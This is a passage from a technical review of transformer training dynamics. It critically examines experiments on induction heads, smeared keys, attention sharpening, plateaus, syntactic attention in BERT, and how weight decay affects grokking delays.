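Even with a firm limit, removing a layer would not isolate the effect of induction, because a second layer provides much more than induction. It adds parameters, lets heads use the output of earlier heads in their queries and values as well as their keys, and lets a second MLP build on features from the first. Sanford and colleagues mention a similar one-layer bound by Peng and colleagues for function composition, applying one lookup to the result of another, as in finding the birthplace of someone's mother. A one-layer model could be worse at using context because it lacks any one of these.

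In the small models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the loss curves of deeper models appear to first separate from that of the one-layer model at the phase change. The extra layers therefore seem to help little before the transition, which makes a general advantage in learning speed a less plausible explanation. However, this observation doesn't distinguish induction from other kinds of composition that might develop at the same time. Olsson and colleagues considered such composition the most compelling alternative for large models, which have many more heads that could perform it.

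### Does smearing help only with induction?

A smeared-key model keeps its depth and adds just one parameter per head, so it avoids most of these problems. But the change is still fat-handed, because every head gains information about the previous token, whether or not it performs induction. The score of a position becomes a weighted sum,

$$q_t \cdot k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,q_t \cdot k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,q_t \cdot k_{j-1}$$

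where $k'_j$ is the smeared key, so a head can favour places where two neighbouring tokens both suit the query. It could attend to "York" more strongly after "New", for example, or treat two pieces of a split word as a unit. Together with the current token, such a head can respond to combinations of three. A longer context contains more useful pairs, so these other uses could improve the in-context learning score too.

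The best evidence on this comes from a close relative of smeared keys. Xu and colleagues shifted both keys and values:

$$\hat{k}_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \hat{v}_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}$$

Each head has its own four trainable coefficients, which can become negative or exceed 1. When the key comes from the previous token and the value from the current one, the head performs induction, as in the worked example. Xu and colleagues proved that one such layer can exactly represent their formal version of an induction head.

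On the synthetic induction task, one layer with shifted keys and values reached perfect accuracy much faster than an ordinary two-layer model with twice the parameters. Four ordinary layers learned no faster than two, as one would expect if the key were the bottleneck.

As what amounts to a negative control, they also generated about 200 random pairs of tokens, assigned a third token to each pair, and trained models to predict the third token from the pair. An ordinary layer can already do this by attending to the previous token, so making induction easier should not help. As expected, the shifted and ordinary models learned equally well at three model sizes. This is evidence against a general speed-up on anything that involves neighbouring tokens. The test does not cover the more worrying case, in which a head searches the context for a particular pair.

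Three other results suggest that the shift affects more than induction. First, the shift made training more stable at a very high learning rate of 0.01, where the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model diverged under all five random seeds and the shifted model converged under all five.

Second, the shift also helped larger models when the prompt contained no examples. After 500 billion tokens of training, a 2.9-billion-parameter model with the shift scored 40.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, when given five worked examples. The ordinary model scored 37.3%. Without examples, the scores were 37.1% and 33.1%, so the advantage was no smaller.

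Third, few heads ended up in the induction arrangement. Xu and colleagues looked at the 128 key-value pairs in the trained 2.9-billion-parameter model and recorded which token dominated each:

| | Key mostly from current token | Key mostly from previous token |
|---|---|---|
| Value mostly from current token | 50 | 17 |
| Value mostly from previous token | 9 | 52 |

Only 17 of the 128 heads combined the previous token's key with the current token's value. In 102 heads, the key and value came mainly from the same token. These counts do not measure how much induction a deep model performs, because it can also build induction heads in the ordinary way. But they suggest that most heads used smeared keys for something other than induction.

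### Controls that would isolate induction

A good control would keep the extra parameter, the smoothing and the access to the previous token, and remove only the help with induction. One candidate is to smear values instead of keys:

$$v_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,v_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,v_{j-1}$$

With smeared values, the last A in the text X A B C A attends to the earlier A, whose value mixes A and X. The head can copy X, the token before the match, but not B, the token after it, so a single layer still cannot perform induction in the simple way. If one-layer models with smeared values also went through the transition, that would be strong evidence against the induction explanation.

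Smearing values would be a misleading control in a two-layer model. With smeared values, a first-layer head that attends to its own position would write the previous token into that position, as the first head of an induction circuit does. Smearing values in the first layer should therefore make induction heads form earlier, so the control would have to smear values only in the second layer.

Smearing keys from two tokens back avoids that difficulty:

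$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-2}$$

The last A would now attend to C, two places after the earlier A, and the head would predict C where B should come. That prediction would be correct in some texts, but in far fewer than ordinary induction. The transition should not appear in one-layer models, and in two-layer models it should happen at roughly the same point in training as before. If it came earlier in two-layer models anyway, smoother keys would be a better explanation than information about the preceding token.

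Another test would be to fix σ(α) at different values instead of training it. In the worked example, B outscores the earlier A only if σ(α) is below one half. Induction should therefore be much harder for one-layer models to learn when σ(α) is above one half than when it is below. If smeared keys only improved training in general, there would be no reason to expect a change at that value.

Nobody appears to have published onset times for induction heads under any of these controls. The nearest experiments are again by Xu and colleagues, who trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens with only the keys or only the values shifted. They also tried mixing two or three earlier tokens into the keys and values, which worked no better than mixing in one. However, they compared the models by overall training loss, which does not show whether an induction transition moved. The wider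 windows also included the immediately preceding token, so they do not isolate the effect of smearing from two tokens back.

### Short convolutions and Canon layers

Later architectures supply the same ingredient more generously. A short causal convolution adds to the vector at each position a learned mixture of the vectors just before it. The version that Allen-Zhu studied, known as a Canon layer, covers four positions:

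$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of a vector has its own weight. A model can apply this mixing before attention, to the queries, keys and values within attention, before the MLP, and inside the MLP.

On the recall task with 500 tokens, a one-layer model with Canon layers reached 100% accuracy with vectors of length 16, as the ordinary two-layer model did. This result, from a different modification and a different task, supports the smeared-key finding that one layer is enough once neighbouring tokens can mix.

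In the other experiments, local mixing also helped models that have enough depth for induction heads anyway. Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to transformers of 8 and 12 layers and trained them on synthetic tasks. With these layers, the models could chain together two to four times as many lookups, evaluate arithmetic expressions about 30% longer, and store 10–15% more facts in their weights. The last result comes from a task that tests memorised biographies, where the context contains no answer to copy. All models had the same training budget, and Allen-Zhu interprets the gains as faster learning of each skill, which could be mistaken for an earlier phase change.

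Given these results with Canon layers, easier access to the previous token may affect more than induction. But Canon layers act in four places, so the results do not prove that smeared keys alone would have such wide effects.

In a later part of the series, Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, compared Canon and ordinary transformers of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. At 8 billion parameters, the Canon model needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the same MMLU score. The Canon models also used a reduced form of position encoding, so this saving is the combined effect of both changes. Earlier induction heads cannot by themselves explain a saving that large. In the models that Xu (2026) tracked, induction circuits formed within about the first 2% of training, so forming them immediately would shorten training by no more than about 2%. The rest of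 the saving must come from something that continues to help after the transition. This could be better induction, but the synthetic tasks suggest that much of it is not induction.

According to Allen-Zhu, the open model Marin, with 535 billion parameters, now applies short convolutions to keys, and Inkling, with 975 billion, applies them to keys and values. Both also apply them to the outputs of attention and MLP layers. In such models, a head can perform induction without an earlier head to copy the previous token. Someone who looks only for the usual two-head circuit could miss this head or misjudge when it formed.

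### How much in-context learning do induction heads explain?

The smeared-key experiment was one of six arguments that Olsson and colleagues made, and they put more weight on ablations. In small attention-only models, removing the contributions of induction heads eliminated nearly all of the in-context learning score. Removing most other heads raised the score, apparently because the model then used context to predict some tokens that it would otherwise have predicted without it. They called the ablations in small models with MLPs only suggestive, since attention and MLP layers may interact. They had no ablations for their large models.

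Their measure of in-context learning is also narrower than the usual meaning of the term. After the phase change, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model have about the same score. Large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text, and the score measures only the improvement after the 50th. Large models are much better at few-shot learning, which means working out a task from a few examples in the prompt. This is a different ability from the one the score measures, so an explanation of a jump in the score may not explain few-shot learning.

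Much of the later dispute depends on this difference. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task the examples illustrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. In ablations across 12 language models, few-shot performance depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. This is strong evidence against the broad claim that induction heads carry out most in-context learning in trained models.

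It is weaker evidence against a role for induction heads in development, because Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training. Induction could therefore help these heads develop even if the finished model no longer depends on it. Olsson and colleagues had noted that their experiment did not exclude such a later change of mechanism. Testing this idea requires an intervention during training.

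*In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) reports an experiment that removed from the training loss every token an induction head could have predicted correctly, so that the model had much less to gain from copying. The resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads, but they still performed about as well as ordinary models on in-context tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. This suggests that strong verbatim copying is not a necessary step towards those abilities, since suppressing it should otherwise have delayed or damaged them.

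Defenders of the induction account can reply that the induction heads became weaker but did not disappear, so a small amount of induction may have been enough. They can also reply that induction heads in large models do more than copy word for word. Olsson and colleagues found one that attends to the corresponding word in another language when the model translates. On random repeated text, this head scored 0.85 for attending to the right place but only 0.20 for copying what it found there. A training loss that does not penalise failure to copy might leave this looser kind of matching largely intact. However, tests built on exact repetition become less informative about induction heads as the definition of an induction head gets looser.

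The smeared-key result and the later challenges are compatible if induction heads cause the early jump in the loss-based score and other heads later account for most few-shot learning. It is still unknown whether the later development depends on the earlier one. One could test this by training large enough models with smeared keys, with smeared values in only the second layer (as a control), and with neither, then tracking few-shot accuracy and function-vector heads alongside the loss-based score. If few-shot learning develops earlier with smeared keys but not in the control, induction heads probably limit how early it can develop. If only the loss-based score shifts, the two abilities probably develop separately.

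## Changing the attention computation to shorten or lengthen a plateau

Smeared keys give attention heads information they would otherwise lack. Other experiments change how quickly a network learns where to attend, without adding information. They test the hypothesis that the loss stays flat mainly because the network has not yet learned to attend to the right positions. If so, making attention easier to learn should shorten the plateau, making it harder should lengthen it, and making other components easier to learn should have little effect.

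### An image task with a hidden first step

In *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2024) built an image task in which a network must first determine which part of the image to classify. Each image has four quadrants. The top left and bottom right hold handwritten digits, each a 1 or a 2, and the other two hold pictures of clothing. The correct answer is the type of clothing at the top right if the digits match, and at the bottom left if they differ. The loss depends only on the final answer, so the network gets no direct training signal for comparing the digits.

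Small vision transformers, which read an image as a sequence of patches, learned to recognise the clothing and then stalled, sometimes for hundreds of epochs. While stalled, they were right about half the time, as expected from picking a corner at random. When Hoffmann and colleagues made the top right corner correct in 65% of images, the networks first learned to always choose it. The researchers counted a jump once held-out accuracy passed 70%, which a network cannot reach without comparing the digits. Training and held-out accuracy jumped together, unlike in grokking.

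In a stalled network, a simple linear classifier could read off both digits at every layer but not which corner held the answer, so the network had represented the digits without combining them. Its early layers put almost no attention on the digits, whereas the early layers of a network that had made the jump did attend to them.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the problem to the softmax. Suppose a head gives position *i* the score $s_i$, the attention weight $a_i$ and the value $v_i$. Its output *z*, and the effect of a small change in one score, are

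$$z = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial s_i} = a_i\,(v_i - z).$$

If a digit receives 1% of the attention, raising its score moves the output by only 1% of the gap between the digit's value and the current output. The key and query weights learn only through the scores, so a head that gives the digits little attention gets only a small gradient toward attending to them. In the first layer of the stalled networks, the gradients on the key and query weights were about 3 to 10 times smaller than those on the value weights.

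### Sharpening attention

The obvious remedy is to make attention less even. Before the softmax, a head divides its scores by a number τ called the temperature, which was 8 in these networks. A lower temperature exaggerates the differences between scores. NormSoftmax, a method from earlier work by Jiang and colleagues, sets the divisor from the scores themselves:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\min(\sigma,\,\tau)}\right)$$

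*Q* and *K* hold the queries and keys, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If all the scores are similar, σ is small, so dividing by it spreads them out. For the image tasks, Hoffmann and colleagues found that dividing by the variance worked better than dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing by the variance spreads close scores much further apart. For example, scores with a standard deviation of 0.1 have a variance of 0.01, so dividing by the variance raises their standard deviation to 10, whereas dividing by σ raises it only to 1.

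Hoffmann and colleagues ran each setup with ten random seeds, for 300 epochs by default. Their averages leave out runs that never jumped, so the last column adds a restricted mean, which counts each of those runs as 300 epochs.

| Setup | Runs that jumped | Mean epoch, successful runs | Restricted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 40 | 3 of 10 | 175 | 262 |
| Temperature 13.3 | 6 of 10 | 181 | 229 |
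| Default (temperature 8) | 7 of 10 | 207 | 235 |
| Weight decay 0.5 instead of 0.05 | 5 of 10 | 178 | 239 |
| Warm-up of 20 epochs instead of 5 | 8 of 10 | 206 | 225 |
| Rescaled gradients | 10 of 10 | 119 | 119 |
| Temperature rising from 1/3 to 8 | 10 of 10 | 74 | 74 |
| Temperature 1/3 | 10 of 10 | 67 | 67 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28 | 28 |

Sharpening attention clearly made the jump happen earlier. Accuracy after the jump stayed at about 89–90%, so the earlier jump did not lead to a worse solution. The evidence that flatter attention delays the jump is weaker. A temperature of 13.3 made no real difference, and with only ten runs per condition, the difference between 3 and 7 successes could be due to chance.

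The runs that failed in the default setup only needed more training. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained for 3,000 epochs, all four runs made the jump under every learning-rate schedule they tried.

### Testing rival explanations

Heavier weight decay did not clearly make the jump come sooner, though it can help with grokking. Among successful runs the jump seems to come 29 epochs sooner, but only half the runs succeeded, and the difference disappears in the restricted mean. A longer warm-up also made almost no difference to the timing.

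A poorly chosen learning rate could also cause a plateau. Hoffmann and colleagues tried nine learning rate schedules with four seeds each and compared the methods using the best schedule for each, so the default network was not tied to one that happened to suit NormSoftmax. Out of 36 runs per method, the default network jumped in 4, a longer warm-up in 14, a temperature of 1/3 in 20, and NormSoftmax in all 36. A longer warm-up therefore makes success less dependent on the schedule, even though it hardly changes when the jump happens under the best schedule.

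If small gradients cause the plateau, enlarging them should shorten it. Hoffmann and colleagues rescaled the gradients on the key, query and value weights in each layer to the same size. On the main task, this brought the jump forward to epoch 119. They then made the task harder by randomly swapping the digit and the clothing within each row, so that a network could no longer find the digits by position, and none of the four runs with rescaled gradients jumped.

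Their explanation for this failure is that most of the gradient on the keys in a stalled network comes from the clothing, so enlarging all of it equally does not direct attention to the digits. This is plausible, but the harder task is weak evidence for it. On that task, a temperature of 1/3 and the longer warm-up each succeeded in only one of four runs, while NormSoftmax succeeded in three. The temperature had not been tuned for this task, and the difference between zero and one success in four runs could be chance.

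The optimiser is a better reason to doubt that the overall size of the gradients matters most. These networks were trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so making every gradient on the keys five times smaller throughout training would barely change the updates. But AdamW cannot correct an imbalance between digits and clothing, because both contribute to the gradient on the same weights.

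Lowering the temperature is also a fat-handed intervention, because it has two effects that could each shorten the plateau. Going from 8 to 1/3 multiplies every score by 24, which makes attention sharper at the start and makes each later change to the keys or queries move the scores 24 times as far. Starting at 1/3 and gradually returning to 8 does not separate these effects, because the temperature rose over the first 150 epochs and the jump came at epoch 74 on average, when the temperature was still below 8.

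The speed-up did not appear on every task. In one variant, the task was to identify either the clothing at the top right or its colour, depending on whether the digits matched. The default network made the jump after 12 epochs, and a temperature of 1/3 delayed it to epoch 21. In another variant, the task was to determine whether both digits belonged to the same group, {1, 2} or {3, 4}. None of the three methods, including NormSoftmax, produced a jump in four runs. Sharper attention seems to help when the network can easily make the comparison once it attends to the right place.

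Hoffmann and colleagues also tried NormSoftmax on less artificial problems. When they trained RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words, on Wikipedia, the sudden improvement came earlier with NormSoftmax. A small GPT-2 model that learned to label handwritten characters from examples in its context also reached higher accuracy with NormSoftmax, but that result is not about timing.

### Plateaus without a softmax

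Gopalani and Hu used linear attention, which multiplies queries by keys and skips the softmax, to rule out the softmax's gradient problem. The plateau remained, so the softmax is not the whole explanation. The softmax may lengthen a plateau that has another cause, since the plateau was longer when they put the softmax back.

The main task is a moving-window sum. The network reads 16 numbers, each from 1 to 16, then outputs the first number followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. For an input that starts 3, 5, 16, the output starts 3, 8, 4. A one-layer transformer with one head soon learns to copy the first number, but it predicts the other outputs poorly until the loss suddenly drops.

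To follow the mechanism separately from performance, Gopalani and Hu defined an attention progress measure, the share of attention that falls on the correct positions:

$$\mathrm{APM} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} |A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)} |A_{ij}|}$$

The set Ω pairs each output with the inputs it depends on. The formula uses absolute values because linear attention can be negative. The measure rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8. Much of the early rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling.

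They then multiplied the attention at the correct positions by a constant *c*, for every output except the first. With *c* = 10, the network left the plateau sooner, whether the change began at step 0, 25, 50 or 75. With *c* = 0.5 or 0.2, it stayed there longer. As a side effect of the plateau, the network's internal vectors for different outputs normally become nearly parallel. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors, normally peaks at about 0.95. With *c* = 10 from the start, it peaked at about 0.6, and only briefly.

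A shift in both directions is better evidence than a speed-up alone, because many changes unrelated to attention could make a network learn faster or slower. But the experimenter must know the correct positions to apply the multiplier, so it gives the network part of the answer. Linear attention also has no softmax to keep the total attention fixed, so *c* = 10 makes the useful signal to later layers ten times stronger. Multiplying attention by 10 at every position would test whether a stronger signal is enough to shorten the plateau. The first output can serve as a negative control, since *c* does not apply to it. If the network also learned to copy the first number sooner, the change would be speeding up more than the choice of where to attend.

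### Transplanting finished components

Gopalani and Hu's transplant experiment has the advantage of comparing components. Trained attention nearly removed the plateau, but a trained MLP or trained embeddings did not. To supply the trained attention, they froze the key and query weights, along with the embeddings and the normalisation before attention, and trained the rest from scratch. Also freezing the attention layer's value and output weights made learning only slightly faster.

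The attention transplant included the embeddings as well as the keys and queries. Transplanting the embeddings with the final output layer instead had little effect, so the keys and queries must account for most of the gain.

The comparison with the MLP is less fair. A trained MLP is fitted to input in the format that the original embeddings and attention layer produced. In the transplant, its input came from new embeddings and new attention weights, which use a different format at first. The attention weights, by contrast, were transplanted with their own embeddings. The MLP may therefore have failed to help because its input was in the wrong format, even if learning the MLP normally takes time too. A fairer test would freeze the trained MLP, embeddings and output layer together, and train only the attention layer. If the plateau persisted, slow learning in the attention layer would be a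 much more convincing cause.

Even then, transplanting a finished component doesn't explain why it normally takes so long to learn. The gradient on attention depends on whether the later layers can use what attention brings them. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) gives a mathematical example using a simplified one-layer model whose weights start at zero. The first updates to the key–query weights are of order 1/*N*², where *N* is roughly the vocabulary size, so attention stays nearly uniform while the feed-forward and value weights learn. Attention can therefore be learned last because it depends on the other parts being learned first.

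### Merged and separate key and query weights

That mutual dependence can create plateaus by itself, and their number depends on how the attention layer stores its weights. Only the product of the key and query matrices affects the attention scores, so many theoretical papers merge the two into a single trainable matrix. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the merged and separate versions on the same task.

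Each prompt contained example pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a list of *D* numbers and *y* is a weighted sum of them. The weights differed from prompt to prompt, so the model had to infer them to predict *y* for a new *x*. The merged model's loss fell in one abrupt drop. When every head's keys and queries were single numbers (rank one), the separate model's loss fell in *D* drops, with a plateau before each. With enough heads, both models can represent the same functions, and both ended at the same solution.

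The difference comes from how many small numbers the model multiplies together. In the merged model, a head's contribution is a value weight times a key–query weight. In the separate model, it is a value weight times a key weight times a query weight. The gradient on each factor is proportional to the product of the others, so if all of them start at a small size $w_0$ and have size *w* at time *t*, then early in training

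$$\text{merged: } \frac{dw}{dt} \propto w \qquad\qquad \text{separate: } \frac{dw}{dt} \propto w^2.$$

The time to grow to a useful size is then proportional to ln(1/$w_0$) in the merged model and roughly to 1/$w_0$ in the separate one. Starting at 0.01 instead of 0.1 would make the first plateau twice as long in the merged model and about ten times as long in the separate model. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, larger starting weights shortened the plateaus in both models.

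The separate model has several drops because its heads learn one direction of the input at a time, starting with the one along which *x* varies most. The time to learn a direction is proportional to 1/ρ², where ρ is the variance of *x* along it. In the main example, the variances were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the last direction should take about 16 times as long as the first. On each plateau, the model does a partial version of the task using only the directions it has learned so far.

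Giving each head more key and query dimensions removes some of these plateaus. With *D* = 8, Zhang and colleagues saw eight plateaus at rank one (one key and query dimension per head), four clear ones at rank two and two at rank four. The dimensions in a head share one value weight. Once it has grown, the head's remaining key and query weights get larger gradients and grow quickly.

This moves a transition unusually cleanly, because it supplies no part of the answer and leaves the task and the final solution unchanged. It also shows that a plateau need not mean the correct positions are hard to identify. Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast between one drop and several after they restored the softmax.

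An earlier comparison in *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) seems to conflict with this finding, because it reports similar training dynamics for merged and separate weights when training data are scarce. The two findings are compatible if the separate matrices in that comparison were full-sized, because the pattern Zhang and colleagues found implies only one clear plateau when a head's rank equals the input dimension. Theorists still often merge the matrices, as in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) and *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026). Real transformers keep them separate and usually give each head a rank well below the width of the model, so their plateaus may differ in number and length from those in merged models.

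Splitting a matrix also changes the attention pattern at the end of training. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) show that training two factors resembles training their product with a learning rate that rises over time. When they raised the learning rate of the keys and queries directly, single-layer models attended more sharply to the informative tokens, at a similar training loss.

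To find out why, Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed the share of attention on informative tokens and trained only the value and output weights. When the value and output weights were separate matrices, a share of 20% was enough to bring the loss close to zero. A larger share still lowered the loss for up to about 100 epochs, but this benefit faded quickly from 40% upwards, so attention tends to settle at around that level. A model can therefore master a task while its attention is still diffuse. A researcher who defined the onset by how concentrated attention is could date the same improvement differently in two models, just because their keys and queries learned at different speeds.

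Changing the training tasks can also shorten a plateau, without any change to the attention computation. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that the loss fell sooner when models trained on several related tasks together than when they trained on any one of them alone. The mixture might still work by helping attention learn faster, but the shorter plateau alone doesn't show that it does.

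### Rewarding and penalising syntactic attention in BERT

In language, grammar gives only an approximate guide to which positions are correct to attend to. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, 2023) studied BERT, an early Google language model that predicts masked words from the words on both sides. In trained BERT models, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues measured this by checking how often the word a head attended to most strongly was the current word's grammatical partner.

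The measure rose abruptly at about the same point in every run, as the loss began to fall steeply. Scores jumped slightly later on BLiMP, a test of whether the model prefers a correct sentence, such as "These patients do respect themselves", to a nearly identical incorrect one. But across 25 finished BERT models that differed only in random seed, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. This doesn't rule out a causal role for syntactic attention, since all 25 had already been through the transition, but it means that observing finished models could not settle the question.

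Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \mu \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma_{ij}$$

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head, added up over both directions. A positive μ penalises syntactic attention and a negative μ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, with three seeds per setup, the results were:

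| Syntactic attention | Loss on masked words | GLUE (language understanding) | BLiMP (grammar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The reward made syntactic attention form earlier and improved the loss early on, but the model ended up much worse at predicting words and no better at grammar. Under a permanent penalty, neither syntactic attention nor performance on grammar showed a clear jump. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. But the penalised model still chose the correct sentence 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it must have learned some grammar in another way.

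The penalty also affects more than syntax. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so the penalty discourages attention to nearby words in general, and the penalised model did spread its attention to more distant words. Penalising attention between unlinked words at the same distances would show how much of the damage this causes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention might act through some closely related property, but they point out that the jump in grammatical ability always followed the jump in syntactic attention, even when they changed the timing of the latter. This makes coincidence unlikely, but the same order would appear if both jumps depended on something else, such as attention to neighbouring words.

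When the penalty was lifted after a short time, syntactic attention formed earlier and more strongly than in an untouched model. This was the most surprising result, because if syntactic attention were simply a bottleneck, blocking it for a while should delay it or, at best, make no difference. Longer penalties delayed and weakened it, and long enough ones eliminated the jump. Chen and colleagues think that syntactic attention competes with another strategy, which relies more on distant context. In penalised models, this strategy produced its own drop in the loss at around step 6,000, and lifting the penalty during that drop gave the worst models.

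A brief penalty improves final quality only slightly. The researchers chose 3,000 steps because that setting had the lowest loss, which tends to exaggerate the benefit, and the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The effect on timing matters more for interpreting such experiments, because the same penalty can make a transition happen earlier or later depending on when the penalty ends.

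## Weight decay and the length of the grokking delay

Weight decay is the best-studied way to change when a network groks. An experimenter can vary its strength, λ, over several orders of magnitude without changing the task or the architecture, and so can measure how the length of the delay depends on λ. Under all the main explanations of grokking, weight decay can help end the plateau, but for different reasons.

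### What weight decay does in each account

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition between two circuits, one that memorises the training pairs and one that generalises. Both give the right answers on the training data, but the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces larger output scores for the same weight norm. Weight decay penalises norm, so the network gradually shifts towards the generalising circuit. Stronger decay should speed up this shift, and without decay the pressure to shift disappears.

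Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argue in *Omnigrok* that grokking depends on the weight norm itself. Plotted against the norm, training loss is L-shaped, high below a critical norm and low everywhere above it. Held-out loss is U-shaped, with low values only in a narrow range of norms. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data early, but it generalises only after weight decay has shrunk the weights into that range. They induced grokking by making the starting weights larger, which is consistent with this account.

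Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay by a change in the network's features. Early on, the network behaves like a linear model. It fits the data with the features it started with and hardly changes them, which researchers call lazy training. Later it learns features suited to the task ("rich" training), and these generalise. Kumar and colleagues expect a delay under three conditions:

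- The initial features match the task poorly.
- There are enough training data for the network to generalise eventually, but not so many that training and held-out loss fall together.
- The network starts out lazy.

Weight decay is not on this list. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) treats it as something that triggers or speeds up the transition from lazy to rich training, and notes that without it the transition tends to come much later and less sharply. A more direct way to avoid the delay is to start the network outside the lazy regime. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear models, Kumar and colleagues removed the delay in several settings by changing the scale of the weights or outputs relative to the targets.

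All three accounts are therefore consistent with more weight decay shortening the delay. They differ on what happens at λ = 0 and on which other changes should affect the delay.

### How long the weights take to shrink

The weight-norm account gives a numerical prediction if one assumes that, once the network has fitted its training data, the gradients are negligible and only weight decay moves the weights. Each step then multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. The squared weight norm, *V*, shrinks by the square of that factor:

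$$V_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\,V_t \approx (1-2\eta\lambda)\,V_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V_t \approx V_{\text{mem}}\,e^{-2\eta\lambda t}$$

Here *t* counts steps from the moment the network has fitted its training data, and $V_{\text{mem}}$ is the squared norm at that moment. If the network generalises once *V* has fallen to $V_{\text{post}}$, then

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(V_{\text{mem}}/V_{\text{post}})}{2\eta\lambda}.$$

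Doubling λ halves the delay if the norms stay the same. The norms matter much less, because the delay depends on them only logarithmically. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a tenfold fall in *V* takes about 1,150 steps, and a hundredfold fall takes only twice as long.

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a theory of the delay on this idea and tested it in 293 training runs. They state the law with ηλ where the derivation above has 2ηλ. But the norm shrinks at rate ηλ, so its square shrinks at rate 2ηλ, as a step in their appendix shows.

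With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay alone would shrink the squared norm at a rate of 2ηλ = 0.002 per step. They fitted an exponential curve to the squared norm during the delay and found a rate of about 0.0014, which is about 30% slower. They compared this rate with 0.001 instead, and concluded that the optimiser amplifies weight decay by about 40%. Slower shrinkage makes more sense than amplification, because a network whose weights shrank freely would soon stop fitting its training data, and the gradients would then push the weights back up.

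### A sweep over weight decay

Truong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, using half of all pairs as training data. They used AdamW with a learning rate η of 0.001 and ran ten seeds at each weight decay strength λ. They defined the onset of grokking as the point where held-out accuracy reached 99%. To compare runs with different norms, they multiplied each delay by λ and divided it by $\ln(V_{\text{mem}}/V_{\text{post}})$. If the contraction formula is right, the result should be 1/(2η), or 500, at every λ.

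| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean onset (steps) | $\ln(V_{\text{mem}}/V_{\text{post}})$ | Rescaled delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 1.94 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 2.37 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 2.40 | 447 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2.28 | 434 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | about 0 | – |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |

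Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the rescaled delay stays within 25% of 500. That is a good result for a formula with no fitted constants, although the formula needs the norm after grokking, which can't be measured in advance. The deviations are partly systematic. The rescaled delay falls as λ rises, so the real delay shrinks somewhat faster than the formula predicts.

Truong and colleagues describe λ ≤ 0.01 as a regime without grokking, but they stopped these runs after 15,000 steps, so the runs are censored and may have grokked later. If the squared norm had to fall by the same factor as at λ = 0.1, the delay at λ = 0.01 would be about 97,000 steps. By the end of those runs the squared norm had fallen by 19%, not far from the 25% that weight decay alone would produce.

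The failures at strong decay are different. At λ = 2, the squared norm was about 600 both when the network had fitted the data and afterwards, so the formula gives a delay of almost zero. Yet the three runs that did generalise took more than 40,000 steps on average. Decay at that strength halves the squared norm in about 170 steps, so the time needed to shrink the weights cannot explain why those runs took so long. More likely, the decay was strong enough to interfere with learning.

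In a comparison of optimisers with the same learning rate and λ = 1, this interference kept plain stochastic gradient descent from ever fitting the training data, because weight decay shrank the weights to almost nothing. AdamW rescales the gradients, so its updates stay large even when the gradients are small, and all five of its runs fitted the data and then grokked.

### Changing the norm ratio instead

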